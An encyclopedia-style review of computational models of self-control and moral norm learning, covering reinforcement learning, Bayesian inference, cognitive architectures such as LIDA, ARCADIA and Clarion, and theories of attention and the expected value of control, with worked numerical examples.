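# Computational models of self-control and moral norm learning

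## What self-control, norms and computational moral agents are

A computational moral agent is a program that chooses or judges actions partly by moral standards. Psychologists write such programs to explain how people do this, and engineers write them so that robots and software can do it too. Much of this work focuses on people's ability to keep to their standards under temptation and to learn standards from others.

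One simple case involves both self-control and norms. A hungry man who has forgotten his wallet stands at a shop counter with a sandwich on it, and nobody is watching. Bello and Bridewell (2017), in *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, describe three things he might do. He might take the sandwich without much thought. He might remember that his morals forbid stealing, and walk away. Or he might break or reinterpret his moral code and take the sandwich after all.

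A full explanation of his conduct has to cover what he knows (that taking the sandwich would be stealing), how he came to know it, and why he does or does not act on it. These can easily vary independently. A visitor from a place where people leave food out for anyone would take the sandwich with a clear conscience, because he never learned the norm. A father who has taught his own children not to steal may eat it anyway, and more instruction would not have helped. A man who has just had lunch walks past without any struggle, so honest behaviour alone is poor evidence of self-control.

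### Self-control and cognitive control

Self-control means acting on one's own goal or standard when a competing impulse, temptation or distraction is active. Hofmann and Inzlicht (2026), in *Self-Regulation*, define it similarly, as resolving a conflict between two motives by advancing one over the other. They treat it as part of self-regulation, the broader process of setting, pursuing and revising goals, which continues even when there is no temptation. Older research concentrated on conflicts between now and later, such as dessert against long-term health. Hofmann and Inzlicht also include conflicts between oneself and others, such as a quiet evening at home against helping a friend move house. Morality needs this wider definition because a hungry man who is certain to get away with stealing food still has a temptation to resist, even though the theft may not harm his future self. The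 goal or standard need not be a good one, so a burglar who steadies his nerves to finish the job is also exercising self-control.

Cognitive control is a narrower idea from neuroscience. It covers the mental processes that override a habitual response or hold attention on a task. In the Stroop task, a standard laboratory test, people name the ink colour of printed words. When the word "red" appears in green ink, they have to hold back the habit of reading the word, which would give the wrong answer. The task involves no moral standard and hardly any temptation, but self-control may consist of small operations like this one. The philosopher Chandra Sripada holds this view, as summarised in *notes on self control*. He thinks a craving or an emotion arrives as a series of brief pulses, each of which tends to evoke some thought or action unless a control process intervenes. On this view, the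 hungry man has to resist again each time his eye returns to the counter.

*The Willpower Paradox* describes a puzzle in the ordinary notion of willpower. People supposedly need self-control when a short-term desire is stronger than their long-term goals, but if a man wants a sandwich more than he wants anything else, it is hard to see where he gets the desire to stop himself. A program needs a definite quantity to compete with the desire, whereas a verbal theory can leave this vague, and much of the disagreement between models of self-control is about what that quantity is. Programming strong inhibition would not be enough either, since Hofmann and Inzlicht report growing evidence that people who are good at self-control rely less on effortful inhibition than psychologists had assumed, and more on good habits and avoiding temptation.

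### Norms, habits, preferences and values

Bello and Malle (2023), in *Computational Approaches to Morality*, describe norms as instructions about how one should or should not act in a context, which communities impose and back with sanctions. Under a fuller definition, an instruction to do or not do something in a context is a norm if enough of a community follows it and demands that others follow it. The share of people who follow a norm (its prevalence) and the strength of the demand can vary separately.

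The demand is what separates a norm from a habit. Somebody who has moved house and, deep in conversation, drives to the old address is acting from habit, and nobody requires it. A preference is a person's own ranking of options; a man who dislikes egg sandwiches does not expect strangers to leave them alone. A value in the everyday sense, such as honesty, is broader than a norm, since it names something worth caring about without specifying an act or an occasion. (In reinforcement learning, described below, "value" has a technical meaning, a number that estimates future reward, and the two senses are easy to confuse.)

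Norms can also be broken. Bello and Bridewell stress that a norm specifies what an agent ought to do but does not determine what it actually does. A thermostat's set point determines its behaviour, so the thermostat cannot violate it. A program with fixed rules cannot violate them either, even if they look moral. Bello and Bridewell reserve the highest of their three levels of control for agents that can consider a norm and depart from it.

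The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two senses of "morality". The normative sense is what is actually good or bad, and the descriptive sense is what people consider good or bad and how that affects their lives. Cognitive scientists mostly study morality in the descriptive sense, so a model can be an excellent account of how someone acquired a norm even if the norm is cruel.

### The main methods

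Reinforcement learning means using the rewards and punishments that follow actions to learn which actions to take. Collins (2024) describes the simplest version in *Reinforcement Learning*. The learner stores an expected value V for a situation or an action, receives a reward r, and computes the prediction error δ = r − V. It then moves the stored value a fraction of the way towards the outcome: V ← V + αδ, where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose taking unguarded food has a stored value of 4, being caught is worth −6, and α is 0.2. The first time the thief is caught, δ is −10 and the value drops to 2. The second time it drops to 0.4, and only the third time does it fall below zero, to −0.88. More complex versions add the discounted value of the next situation to r, so an action can gain value from the situation it leads to as well as from its immediate reward.

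This procedure is model-free, meaning that the learner chooses by stored values and does not represent why an action is rewarded. A model-based learner predicts each action's consequences from a mental map of which situations lead to which others and what rewards each holds. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, illustrate the difference with a blocked road. A model-based driver who hears about the blockage replans at once, while a model-free driver has to run into it, because the stored value is a single total that does not record which part depended on that road. In the same way, news of a hidden camera immediately changes a model-based thief's choice but does not change a model-free thief's values. Using the map requires more computation, and errors accumulate the further ahead one simulates. Drummond and Niv therefore expect the brain to use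 both methods, and they describe a proposal by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues that the brain relies on the more certain estimate for each decision. Psychologists broadly agree that some behaviour is habitual and some goal-directed, but Collins, who is more cautious, cites increasing evidence that the model-free and model-based algorithms do not divide up the underlying processes correctly.

Bayesian inference revises the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence. *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the posterior probability P(h|d) of a hypothesis h given data d as P(d|h)P(h), the likelihood times the prior probability, divided by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses. For example, a stranger at a conference cannot tell whether the sandwiches on a table are free or for sale, and gives each possibility a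 probability of one half. The stranger expects each passer-by to take one without paying with probability 0.6 if they are free and 0.1 if they are for sale. Three people walk past and take nothing. The likelihood of this is 0.4³ = 0.064 if the sandwiches are free and 0.9³ = 0.729 if they are for sale. The probability that they are for sale therefore rises to about 0.92, and the stranger has learned something close to a norm without reward, punishment or instruction.

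A cognitive architecture, such as Soar, ACT-R or Clarion, is a general program for perception, memory, motivation and action in which researchers can simulate many different tasks. As Bello and Bridewell outline it, Soar works in cycles. It takes in percepts, elaborates them with stored knowledge, and selects a single operator to apply. If its preferences do not settle which operator to use, it opens a subordinate state and simulates the options before choosing. Architectures are attractive for moral psychology because the same machinery that makes moral decisions must also do arithmetic or plan a route, so the modeller has less freedom to invent a special part for each moral finding. Architectures can contain reinforcement learning or probabilistic inference as components, so these methods are not always alternatives to each other.

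Many modellers start from dual-process theory, which the psychologist Joshua Greene developed for moral judgment, although it is not an algorithm. On Greene's account, fast emotional responses tend to support judgments that respect rules and rights, while slower, controlled thought tends to support cost-benefit reasoning, which means choosing the act with the best overall consequences even when a moral rule forbids it. For example, most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but most reject pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, although either act would kill one person to save five. Greene attributes the difference to an emotional aversion to the push. In 2008 Greene and colleagues reported that a distracting mental task slowed cost-benefit judgments but not the others. The theory is more about how people judge dilemmas than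 how they act under temptation. Willpower is ordinarily thought to help people follow a rule despite an impulse to break it, but in Greene's dilemmas the impulse is to follow the rule, and controlled thought leads people to set it aside.

### Two aims and five kinds of evidence

Explaining people and building agents place different requirements on a program. Bello and Malle trace the first aim to empirical moral science and the second largely to philosophical ethics, whose principles researchers in "machine ethics" try to build into artificial agents. *Computational ethics* proposes to pursue both together, informing the engineering of ethical AI while describing human moral judgment in computational terms. The aims can conflict. A shop robot that never steals is a success for its engineers however it works internally, but it fails as a model of the hungry man, who sometimes steals.

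For the explanatory aim, what counts is how closely a program is tied to human data. The ties form a rough ladder:

1. Reproducing a known pattern: the program, when run, shows an effect that experimenters had already found.
2. Fitting individual choices: researchers adjust the program's parameters, such as the learning rate, to match what each participant chose, and compare the fit with that of rival models.
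3. Predicting new behaviour: the program forecasts what people will do in a situation that played no part in building or fitting it.
4. Matching brain signals: some quantity inside the program, such as the prediction error, rises and falls with activity in the brain.
5. Predicting the effect of an intervention: the program forecasts what will change when somebody alters the mechanism with a drug, a lesion, a distraction or a course of training.

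Matching an average pattern of behavior is the weakest test of a model because quite different programs can generate the same pattern. Fitting individual choices is a stricter test. According to *computational modeling of moral decisions*, researchers had long used such methods to study perception and reward and only recently applied them to moral cognition. A good fit can still mislead. Collins warns that reinforcement-learning models are flexible enough to fit behavior that other processes, such as working memory, produce, so that behavior can be wrongly attributed to reinforcement learning.

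Animal research on habits has produced some of the stronger kinds of evidence, including interventions on the brain. Edward Thorndike held that rewards strengthen a bond between a stimulus and a response, while Edward Tolman held that animals learn which action brings which outcome. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, comes to associate that food with illness. Thorndike's theory predicts that the rat will keep pressing, and Tolman's predicts that it will stop. In the experiments that Drummond and Niv review, moderately trained rats pressed much less and extensively trained rats kept pressing, so each theory was right about one stage of learning. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, made overtrained rats sensitive again to the food's lost value, while damage to the prelimbic cortex removed that sensitivity from moderately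 trained rats. How strongly such results support a model depends on when the model was written. Behavioural findings of this kind led Daw and colleagues to link habits with model-free learning, so those findings are only weak evidence for their model.

The best-known success of reinforcement learning is in matching brain signals. The firing of dopamine neurons resembles the prediction error. Collins describes evidence that this signal causes learning rather than just accompanying it, but adds that dopamine also carries other information. A model can match a brain signal and still predict behaviour badly, so the rungs are not strictly cumulative.

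### An early model and the state of the field

Around 2010, Wallach, Franklin and Allen made an early attempt to fit moral choice into a whole cognitive architecture in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. They used LIDA, which Franklin's group based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. In that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for attention, and the winner's content goes out to all the rest. LIDA repeats a cycle of sensing, attending and acting five to ten times a second. It makes most choices in one cycle but uses many when it deliberates.

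Their example is an employee who feels the urge to copy the office's licensed Photoshop onto a home computer. A process called a proposer brings the idea to attention, and a timer starts. Because memory links copying with stealing, the idea retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal". An objector process brings the rule to attention and stops the timer. A supporter ("I'd use it for work") restarts it. If the timer runs out with no fresh objection, the agent copies the software. To keep the agent from deliberating forever, each process weakens every time it gets attention, and the timer runs for less time after each restart. The agent can therefore give in when a strong urge outlasts a weak scruple. With repetition, the rule can become automatic. The agent forms a concept such as "don't copy software without a licence" and attaches bad feelings to it, and the proposal stops coming up.

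LIDA has a place for knowing a norm, making it second nature and acting on it. But it had not been tested, and as an account of human moral choice it does not reach the first rung. An earlier program, IDA, ran and found new postings for US sailors, but LIDA was only partly built, and Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that their ideas for meeting its remaining challenges had "no proof of concept". They also called the model morally neutral, since an agent built on it might follow strong impulses without considering anyone else.

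Later work covers some parts of morality more than others. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, divide the moral domain into behaviour, judgments, sanctions, emotions and communication. Bello and Malle found that most computational work addressed moral decisions, often with rule-based systems rooted in formal logic and more recently with reinforcement learning. There were fewer models of moral judgment, including a few of blame, partly because judging someone draws on causal and counterfactual reasoning and an understanding of other minds. Emotions, sanctions and communication had received even less attention. Few programs therefore model blame, and fewer model guilt, though both are likely part of how people come to hold norms.

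## Self-control as directing attention to norms and goals

In LIDA, a rule against stealing affects a decision only if it gets attention before the timer runs out. Bello and Bridewell, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, base a theory of self-control on this kind of dependence on attention. They think a person keeps to a standard by directing attention towards the standard and how it applies to the case, and away from whatever would undermine it. The theory is mostly a specification for programs that have yet to be written, but they hope to implement it in ARCADIA, their working architecture.

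### Three levels of control

AI researchers use the word "autonomous" loosely. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015) pointed out in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* that it can refer to a shallow system that only reacts or to an architecture that reflects much of human cognition. Bello and Bridewell therefore sort agents into levels, numbered from zero, based on how the agents control their actions.

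Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots have control0. Their designers decide in advance which variables matter and which action to take in each state. If two incompatible actions come up at once, the system chooses between them by a fixed ordering or at random. A program that has learned from rewards which action to take in each situation also has only control0, because it still follows a built-in principle, such as maximising utility, that it cannot examine.

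An agent with control1 can work out something new about its situation when its rules do not settle what to do. Bello and Bridewell's natural example is a thirsty deer that smells a bear near a stream. Whether she drinks or runs depends partly on how far she is from safety and on which of these facts draws her attention. Their artificial example is Soar, which simulates its options in a substate when it reaches an impasse, where its preferences do not settle the choice. Such an agent compares actions by their predicted effects, but the principle it uses to rank them is as fixed as the thermostat's.

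Control2 adds explicit norms and commitment. The principles become norms that the agent can reason about and sometimes set aside. A delivery robot at the lowest level always takes the cheapest route. A robot with control2 would treat "keep costs down" as advice, and might ignore it when it did not know the costs but had a good idea of the benefits. Commitment is the ability to stick to a choice despite distractions and second thoughts.

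### What attention has to do

Bello and Bridewell claim that attention makes both ingredients possible, provided that it is rich enough. They set six requirements:

1. Attention is limited and selective.
2. It can turn outward to the surroundings or inward to memories and thoughts.
3. Something can capture it, or the agent can direct it on purpose.
4. It biases mental processing towards some things at the expense of others.
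5. It helps separate mental processes to work together.
6. It helps to make information conscious.

A thermostat needs none of these. Soar meets the first three because, when a conflict interrupts the agent's routine, an impasse makes the agent elaborate selected operators in an internal substate. But Soar does not distinguish actions performed by rote from those open to reflection, and its agents are not aware of the norms that guide them. Bello and Bridewell use "awareness" in a thin sense, meaning roughly that the agent can reason about the information and report it. An agent without this awareness cannot treat a norm as a reason or veto what it is about to do, so they think it could not be accountable, just as a sleepwalker is not.

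They argue for conscious access at some length but say little about why control2 needs the fourth and fifth requirements. It probably needs them because judging an act by a norm combines perception, memory and prediction, and the agent has to keep all three focused on the same question while hunger draws its attention to another.

Bello and Bridewell's most debatable claim is that an artificial agent doesn't properly choose unless it represents the alternatives in some analogue of consciousness. People often act honestly without considering alternatives, as when a shopper walks past unguarded food without a thought. Bello and Bridewell accept that unconscious norms can guide people, an idea they trace back to Aristotle, but they concentrate on explicit norms because people cite them as reasons and argue about them when assigning blame. Their theory therefore covers deliberate norm-following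 and leaves out habit, which may account for most of the norm-following people do.

### The sandwich, step by step

The hungry man without his wallet shows how an explicit norm would work. He sees the sandwich, thinks of taking it, and recalls that he should not steal. The norm does not refer to sandwiches or shop counters, so to apply it he has to work out whether it covers this type of thing and this particular item, whether he has explicit or implied permission to take the item, and what would happen if he did.

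Some of these need sustained attention of their own. Even if nobody has said that the food on a counter is free, a plate of small cubes of cheese with cocktail sticks implies it, while a wrapped sandwich with a price does not. The man also has to look for exceptions and for competing norms, such as one against letting oneself starve. Bello and Bridewell suggest that an agent could rank conflicting norms by their source, for instance by putting a religious injunction above a workplace protocol. It could also look for a different action that satisfies both.

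Suppose he finds no exception. He reasons that taking the sandwich would be stealing because he has no permission. Buying it would give him permission, but he has no money. He could also get permission by asking or negotiating, so he might offer to pay later. Reasoning about the norm has led him to an action that was not among his original options. A control1 agent that compared "take it" with "leave it" would not have found this action, however accurate the comparison.

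He may also conclude that taking the sandwich is stealing and take it anyway. To a bystander this looks the same as a thoughtless grab, but on Bello and Bridewell's account it involves far more control, because he considered the norm before breaking it. They regard the ability to depart from instructions as essential to human-level agency.

The example is seriously incomplete as an explanation of human conduct because it describes how the man could end up bargaining, leaving or stealing, but no quantity in it determines which he does. LIDA at least had a timer and an urge of a certain strength. Without something similar, the account cannot predict whether a hungrier man would steal more often, or how much a stronger belief in the norm would help him resist.

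### Protecting a choice from temptation

Deciding to resist a temptation, such as a sandwich, is of little use if the person later changes his mind. Bello and Bridewell's answer builds on the fact that perception and action influence each other. For example, people turn their heads, put on headphones and close windows to block street noise. An agent can use such actions to protect its decisions if it knows how its perceptions, mental states and actions affect one another, and can predict which action will reduce a temptation.

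A woman who has decided to eat healthily wants a coffee, and the nearest café also sells donuts. If she simply goes in, she notices that she is hungry, finds that a donut is the only thing on offer that would help, and buys one. With knowledge of her own mind, she could predict this sequence and interrupt it at any point. She could go to another café, or go in with the explicit goal of not buying a donut and keep that goal in mind. At home, she could put donuts out of sight or occupy her thoughts by rehearsing a song or the weekly shopping list.

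This loosely fits Hofmann and Inzlicht's point that people with good self-control rely more on avoiding temptation than on fighting it. But someone may avoid the café from habit, without predicting anything about donuts, so a theory of attention needs evidence that the prediction caused the avoidance.

The 2017 article also left open how a considered action turns into an intention. Bridewell later addressed that question in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, using a model from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. In her model, an abstract, long-range intention (eat better) guides the choice of a concrete one (eat that apple), which in turn sets the details of a movement. Bridewell adds that intentions set priorities for attention, and that a new intention can displace the earlier priorities. A driver who decides to retune the radio, for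 example, may stop attending to the route and miss a clearly marked exit and the satnav's instructions. One protection is an implementation intention, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's term for a small plan in the form of a simple rule, such as "when I reach the till, I will order only coffee". Bridewell presents these as abilities to build and test, but warns that a program with one or two of them does not yet have intentions in the ordinary sense.

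### What ARCADIA has simulated

ARCADIA stands for Adaptive, Reflective Cognition in an Attention-Driven Integrated Architecture. *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture* (Bridewell and Bello, 2015) describes its three parts. Many components work in parallel on jobs such as finding edges or comparing sizes, and the system cannot inspect their workings. Their results go into a shared store called accessible content, which roughly corresponds to what a person could report. One item in that store is the focus of attention. On every cycle, the system sends the focus to all the components, collects their new results and picks the next focus using an "attentional strategy", a priority list written for the task. Like LIDA, the design borrows from global workspace theory.

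The 2015 program built up objects gradually from images and was prone to change blindness, the human tendency to miss even large changes in a scene. In *Inattentional Blindness in a Coupled Perceptual–Cognitive System*, Bridewell and Bello (2016) simulated a failure that bears more directly on self-control: people absorbed in a task often do not see other things in plain view. In one study they cite, only 25% of people who crossed a courtyard while talking on a phone noticed a clown on a unicycle, compared with more than half of the others who crossed it.

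The simulation used an experiment by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock. A cross appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants judged which of its two lines was longer. On the third trial, a black square appeared beside the cross without warning, and about a quarter of participants missed it in various versions of the experiment. When Mack and Rock later told participants to ignore the cross and look for other objects, almost everyone saw the square.

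ARCADIA processed a video of such trials at one frame per 25 milliseconds, so it had eight cycles to look, compare and remember. One component could suppress attention to everything outside the centre of the screen. When this component was off, the square drew attention first, and the program still had time to compare the lines and store the result. When it was on, the program attended to the cross first. The program then went on to register the square if the suppression ended as soon as the comparison was complete, but not if the suppression took several cycles to fade.

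This result gives ARCADIA the weakest level of evidence, that of a program that reproduces a known pattern. The modellers chose the suppression setting for each condition, so the program shows that slow release is enough to cause blindness, but it does not predict that a quarter of people will be blind, or which ones. They also did not model the first trials, which lead people to ignore the rest of the screen.

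Bridewell and Bello suggest that any system able to control its focus will have this kind of tunnel vision. It can help self-control, since a dieter deep in a phone call may walk past the donuts without seeing them. It can also interfere, as when a shopper intent on lunch misses the sign that says where to pay.

In *Time-Based Resource Sharing in ARCADIA*, O'Neill, Bridewell and Bello (2018) extended ARCADIA to working memory using the complex span task, in which people memorise items and do another task in between. Holding a goal in mind amid interruptions is surely part of commitment, but none of these three simulations contains a norm, a temptation or a desire. The attentional strategies in the two vision programs are also fixed lists, which is awkward for a theory in which relying on fixed procedures is a shortcoming of lower-level agents. Bello and Bridewell say that ARCADIA has the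 functions that control2 requires. To demonstrate this, a program would have to revise its own priorities after predicting that it would otherwise give in to temptation. Bello and Bridewell (2025) returned to the subject in *Self-control on the path toward artificial moral agency*, published in *Cognitive Systems Research*.

### Self-control in small pieces

The donut example treats "wanting a donut" as a single thing for the agent to manage. *The atoms of self-control* (Sripada, 2021) instead treats a craving as a series of brief "response pulses", each of which lasts hundreds of milliseconds and affects one mental system. In a craving for a donut, separate pulses would draw the eyes to the counter, bring back the taste, prompt the thought that one donut won't hurt, and start the hand moving.

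Sripada bases this on laboratory tasks like the Stroop test. In the anti-saccade task, a cross moves to one side and people have to look to the opposite side. In the think/no-think task, they learn pairs of words, and when they later see one word of a pair in red, they have to avoid thinking of the other. People understand the instructions and want to follow them, but the wrong impulse still arises every time, even after hundreds of trials.

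Sripada distinguishes three kinds of control action that stop a pulse. People can stop a movement, redirect their attention, or suppress a memory or thought. Stopping a movement involves starting a separate stopping process, not just ceasing to move. He claims that people never act directly on a craving, only on its pulses, so resisting a craving means performing a long and skilled series of these small actions.

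A simple calculation shows why that might be hard. Suppose a woman blocks each pulse with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that one miss is enough to make her buy the donut. If she stands in the queue for 100 pulses, she resists them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If she leaves after 20, the probability is about 0.82. On these assumptions, even excellent control will probably fail during a long wait, so it makes sense to walk away early, as Bello and Bridewell's dieter does.

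The evidence for the component processes is good, since experimenters have studied these tasks for decades and can measure both the impulses and the stopping. The evidence that emotions and cravings work through streams of the same pulses is more indirect, because looking away from a moving cross involves hardly any temptation. The word "skilled" also needs explaining. *The skill of self-control* (Bermúdez, 2021) describes the guidance problem, which is that an intention such as "eat less sugar" is abstract, while the control processes that carry it out have to be detailed and sensitive to the moment. A program based on Sripada's account would need a way to translate abstract intentions into detailed control, including a way to detect that a tactic is failing and change it.

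### Changing priorities without willpower

Attention is one of Sripada's three families of control action. In *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, the philosopher Sebastian Watzl explains self-control entirely through attention, at least when people resist a present temptation by changing their own minds. In his example, Christina stops at a pastry shop on the way home. At that moment she wants a cookie more than the run and salad she had planned, though she firmly believes she should stick to the plan.

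Watzl traces the puzzle about willpower to the seemingly obvious principle that someone who prefers one of two options, and thinks both are available, will take the one she prefers if she intentionally takes either. This implies that Christina cannot resist a cookie if she prefers it, and has nothing to resist if she does not. Some theorists avoid the puzzle by adding a special power, such as a faculty of willpower, a limited supply of mental energy, or a rational system separate from the emotional one.

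Watzl rejects the seemingly obvious principle that preferences lead straight to actions. He argues that attention comes between them and gives some mental states priority over others. Christina can lower the priority of her desire for the cookie, and so disconnect it from her actions, while the desire stays just as strong. A simple program could model this by multiplying each preference by a priority. If the cookie scores 8 and the run 5, and both have a priority of 0.5, she chooses the cookie by 4 to 2.5. If she shifts the priorities to 0.3 for the cookie and 0.7 for the run, she chooses the run by 3.5 to 2.4, although she still likes the cookie more.

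Watzl insists that the shift of attention in self-control is something the agent does. Jeanette Kennett, another philosopher, also explains self-control by changes of attention but denies that they are intentional actions. Watzl worries that such changes may look too much like luck. If Christina is tempted by a cookie but suddenly remembers her overdue taxes and forgets the cookie, she has avoided temptation without exercising self-control. He allows that Kennett could answer by requiring a reliable ability to shift attention at the right time, but thinks this still leaves out the agent's choice.

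Sripada and Watzl seem to disagree most clearly about stopping a movement. If a separate stopping process can halt a hand already reaching for the cookie, attention is not the only means of control. A defender of Watzl could reply that the person has to give priority to stopping before that process starts. Experiments on button presses do not obviously settle this question.

Watzl's argument is philosophical, and for the empirical details he refers readers to psychologists who treat self-control as one kind of value-based choice. *Attentional and motivational mechanisms of self control* contrasts a similar "shifting priorities" model, held by some psychologists, with the idea that willpower is a limited resource, which it argues is incompatible with many findings. Those findings support Watzl's case against special powers, but they do not show that attention takes the place of those powers.

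### Noticing the conflict

All these accounts need something to trigger control. Christina has to shift her priorities at the right moment, and the hungry man has to recall the norm before he eats the sandwich. Polaris Koi, a philosopher at the University of Turku, argues that the usual picture of self-control neglects this step. In that picture, top-down processes, driven by goals, restrain bottom-up processes, driven by stimuli and impulses. Koi thinks this is misleading because self-control requires detecting conflict, which is itself a bottom-up process. In the brain, this detection depends on the ventral attention circuit, which redirects attention to unexpected events, interacting with the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to conflict. Top-down control can begin only after they have detected a conflict.

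The objection does not refute Bello and Bridewell, because their requirements let events capture attention as well as letting the agent direct it. Soar's impasse is a simple conflict detector, but it detects ties between operators, and temptation often involves no tie. The man at the counter may have one strong preference and a norm he has not yet thought of. The step "he recalls the norm" therefore leaves much of the problem unexplained. An agent with excellent norms and attention could still steal the sandwich because nothing prompted it to consult those norms.

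ARCADIA could probably support a remedy. Its 2015 version had a component that detected colour changes, and its priority list ranked them above everything else. A similar component could compare the current action with stored goals and norms and give any mismatch the highest priority. It would also have to keep working while the agent was absorbed in a task, which is when the 2016 program failed to register the square.

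Koi's thesis rests on an interpretation of brain research, and a link between brain regions and conflict does not by itself show that self-control is impossible without those regions. An intervention would test the thesis better. If detecting a conflict is a separate step, a cue that makes people notice the conflict should improve their self-control even when it tells them nothing new and doesn't change the strength of the desire or the norm. The cue should help much less if people had already noticed the conflict.

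## Self-control as weighing effort and committing in advance

Once the hungry man has noticed that taking the sandwich would be stealing, he still has to decide how hard to resist. Many psychologists and neuroscientists think people decide this by weighing what self-control would achieve against the effort it takes. Models built on this idea include a quantity that determines whether he walks away, which Bello and Bridewell's account lacks. People can also prepare while a temptation is still distant, so that resisting it later takes less effort.

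### The expected value of control

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, treat control as a signal with an identity and an intensity. In the Stroop task, the identity might be "name the ink colour", and the intensity is how strongly the signal supports that task against the habit of reading. They illustrate this with an older neural network that has stronger connections to spoken answers from printed words than from colours. Without a control signal, the network reads the word. A unit representing the colour-naming task can boost the colour pathway, and the network names the colour more reliably as this unit becomes more active.

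The expected value of control (EVC) of a signal depends on the signal and on the person's current state:

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

Shenhav and colleagues propose that the brain selects the control signal with the highest total value. A signal's total value is the probability-weighted sum of the values of the outcomes that might follow, minus the signal's cost, which rises with its intensity. As in reinforcement learning, an outcome's value includes the discounted value of what follows, in this case the best control available from then on.

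Suppose that someone doing the Stroop task earns 10 points for each correct answer. Weak control gives the right answer 60% of the time and takes effort equivalent to losing 0.5 points. Moderate control gives it 85% of the time and takes effort equivalent to losing 1.5 points, and strong control gives it 95% of the time and takes effort equivalent to losing 4. After subtracting effort, the expected values are 5.5, 7 and 5.5, so moderate control is best, and the person will make some mistakes that more effort would have prevented. If a correct answer earns 40 points, the values become 23.5, 32.5 and 34, so strong control is best.

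This offers a solution to the puzzle about willpower, because the strength of a response is separate from the value of its outcome. People read the word in the Stroop task even though they gain nothing by it. Similarly, the hungry man may reach for the sandwich even though he values honesty more, which gives him a reason to put effort into control.

Such a theory can explain any choice after the event, because researchers can always infer that control took too much effort if the man steals and little enough if he doesn't. They can avoid this problem only by measuring the effort separately. Shenhav and colleagues cite experiments in which people avoided tasks that demand control, and sometimes gave up a reward to do so. The size of the reward gives a rough measure of how much people want to avoid the effort, at least in laboratory tasks. Resisting the temptation to steal may take a very different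 amount of effort. People also have to estimate the benefits of control, and they may learn from experience when it is worth relying on a moral rule.

Shenhav and colleagues assign the calculation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, part of the region that Koi connects with detecting conflict. Other areas, such as the lateral prefrontal cortex, then carry out the decision. Conflict is one of several signs that a task needs more control, along with errors, pain and slow responses. In one experiment they review, activity in the region increased with both the money at stake and the difficulty of the task.

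Sheth and colleagues studied patients before and after a cingulotomy, an operation that damages part of this region. Neurons there responded to conflict in a Stroop-like task. Before the operation, patients responded faster to a conflicting trial if the previous trial had also involved conflict, as though they had already increased their control. This advantage disappeared after the operation. The region therefore seems to matter for adjusting control, but one would expect the same result if it only detected conflict and other areas weighed the costs.

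Brain scans and recordings from single neurons also give opposite results. Scans show more activity when a conflicting trial follows an easy one, but the neurons fired more when it followed another conflicting trial. Shenhav and colleagues can accept both results because they give the region two functions, monitoring the need for control and setting its strength. But because their theory fits opposite results, neither result gives it much support. Clairis and Lopez-Persem review the debate over this region, including rival theories that it computes the value of leaving the current activity for another and that it represents errors at several levels.

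### Drives, goals and effort in Clarion

Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, put a similar calculation inside a whole cognitive architecture, Clarion. It has an explicit level of rules, which a person can acquire from instruction, and an implicit level of neural networks, which learn mostly by trial and error. A number between 0 and 1, the "explicitness", sets how far the explicit level controls behaviour. Gomez and Sun regard self-control largely as the choice of this number. Clarion makes the choice in five steps:

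1. It works out the strength of each drive by multiplying a stimulus level (how relevant the situation is to the drive) by a deficit (how strongly this person tends to feel it).
2. It selects a goal at random, with better odds for goals that serve strong drives.
3. It computes the goal's value by multiplying each drive's strength by how well the goal would satisfy that drive, and adding up the results.
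4. It gives each level of explicitness a utility, U = explicitness × (a × value − c), where a is the weight on benefits and c is the cost of explicit thought.
5. It picks a level using a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of level j is e^(Uⱼ/τ) divided by the sum of e^(Uᵢ/τ) over all the levels. The "temperature" τ sets how random the choice is.

Gomez and Sun's simulated participants have a drive for achievement with a stimulus level of 0.7 and a deficit that starts at 1, which gives an initial drive strength of 0.7. For participants who exert self-control, the satisfaction value is 0.9, so the value of the goal is 0.63. With a = 1 and c = 0.16, the expression in brackets equals 0.47. For simplicity, suppose that only two levels of explicitness are available, 0.9 and 0.1. Their utilities are 0.423 and 0.047, and at Gomez and Sun's temperature of 0.8, Clarion selects the more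 explicit level about 62% of the time. If the deficit falls to 0.46, the expression in brackets falls to 0.13 and the probability drops to 53%.

The utility in step 4 is linear in explicitness, so the best level is the most explicit one available when a × value exceeds c and the least explicit one when it falls short. Clarion selects an intermediate level only because of the randomness in step 5. In the Stroop example above, by contrast, moderate control was best because each further increase in intensity brought a smaller gain at a higher cost. Clarion could probably reproduce this if its cost term grew faster than explicitness.

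The deficit falls because exerting control partly satisfies the drive for achievement, much as eating satisfies hunger. Someone who has just worked hard at one task is therefore less motivated to work hard at the next. Inzlicht (2012), in *What is ego depletion*, had similarly described fatigue as a temporary shift in motivation and attention, and Clarion formalizes part of that idea.

### Two simulated experiments

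Gomez and Sun tested their account of fatigue on an experiment from Schmeichel's *Attention control, memory updating, and emotion regulation temporarily reduce the capacity for executive control* (2007). The 141 participants watched a silent video of a woman being interviewed while unrelated words appeared on the screen. One group had to ignore the words, and the other just watched. Then 79 of the 141 tried to remember words while checking equations, and the other 62 tried to remember the last word of each sentence they heard while answering questions about the sentences.

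People who had ignored the words in the video scored 32.88 on the equation test and 34.87 on the sentence test, while the others scored 34.68 and 38.32. The Clarion simulation produced scores of 31.8 and 33.5 for the first group and 35.1 and 38.0 for the second. Both simulated differences are in the right direction but larger than the human ones, and the difference on the equation test is nearly twice as large.

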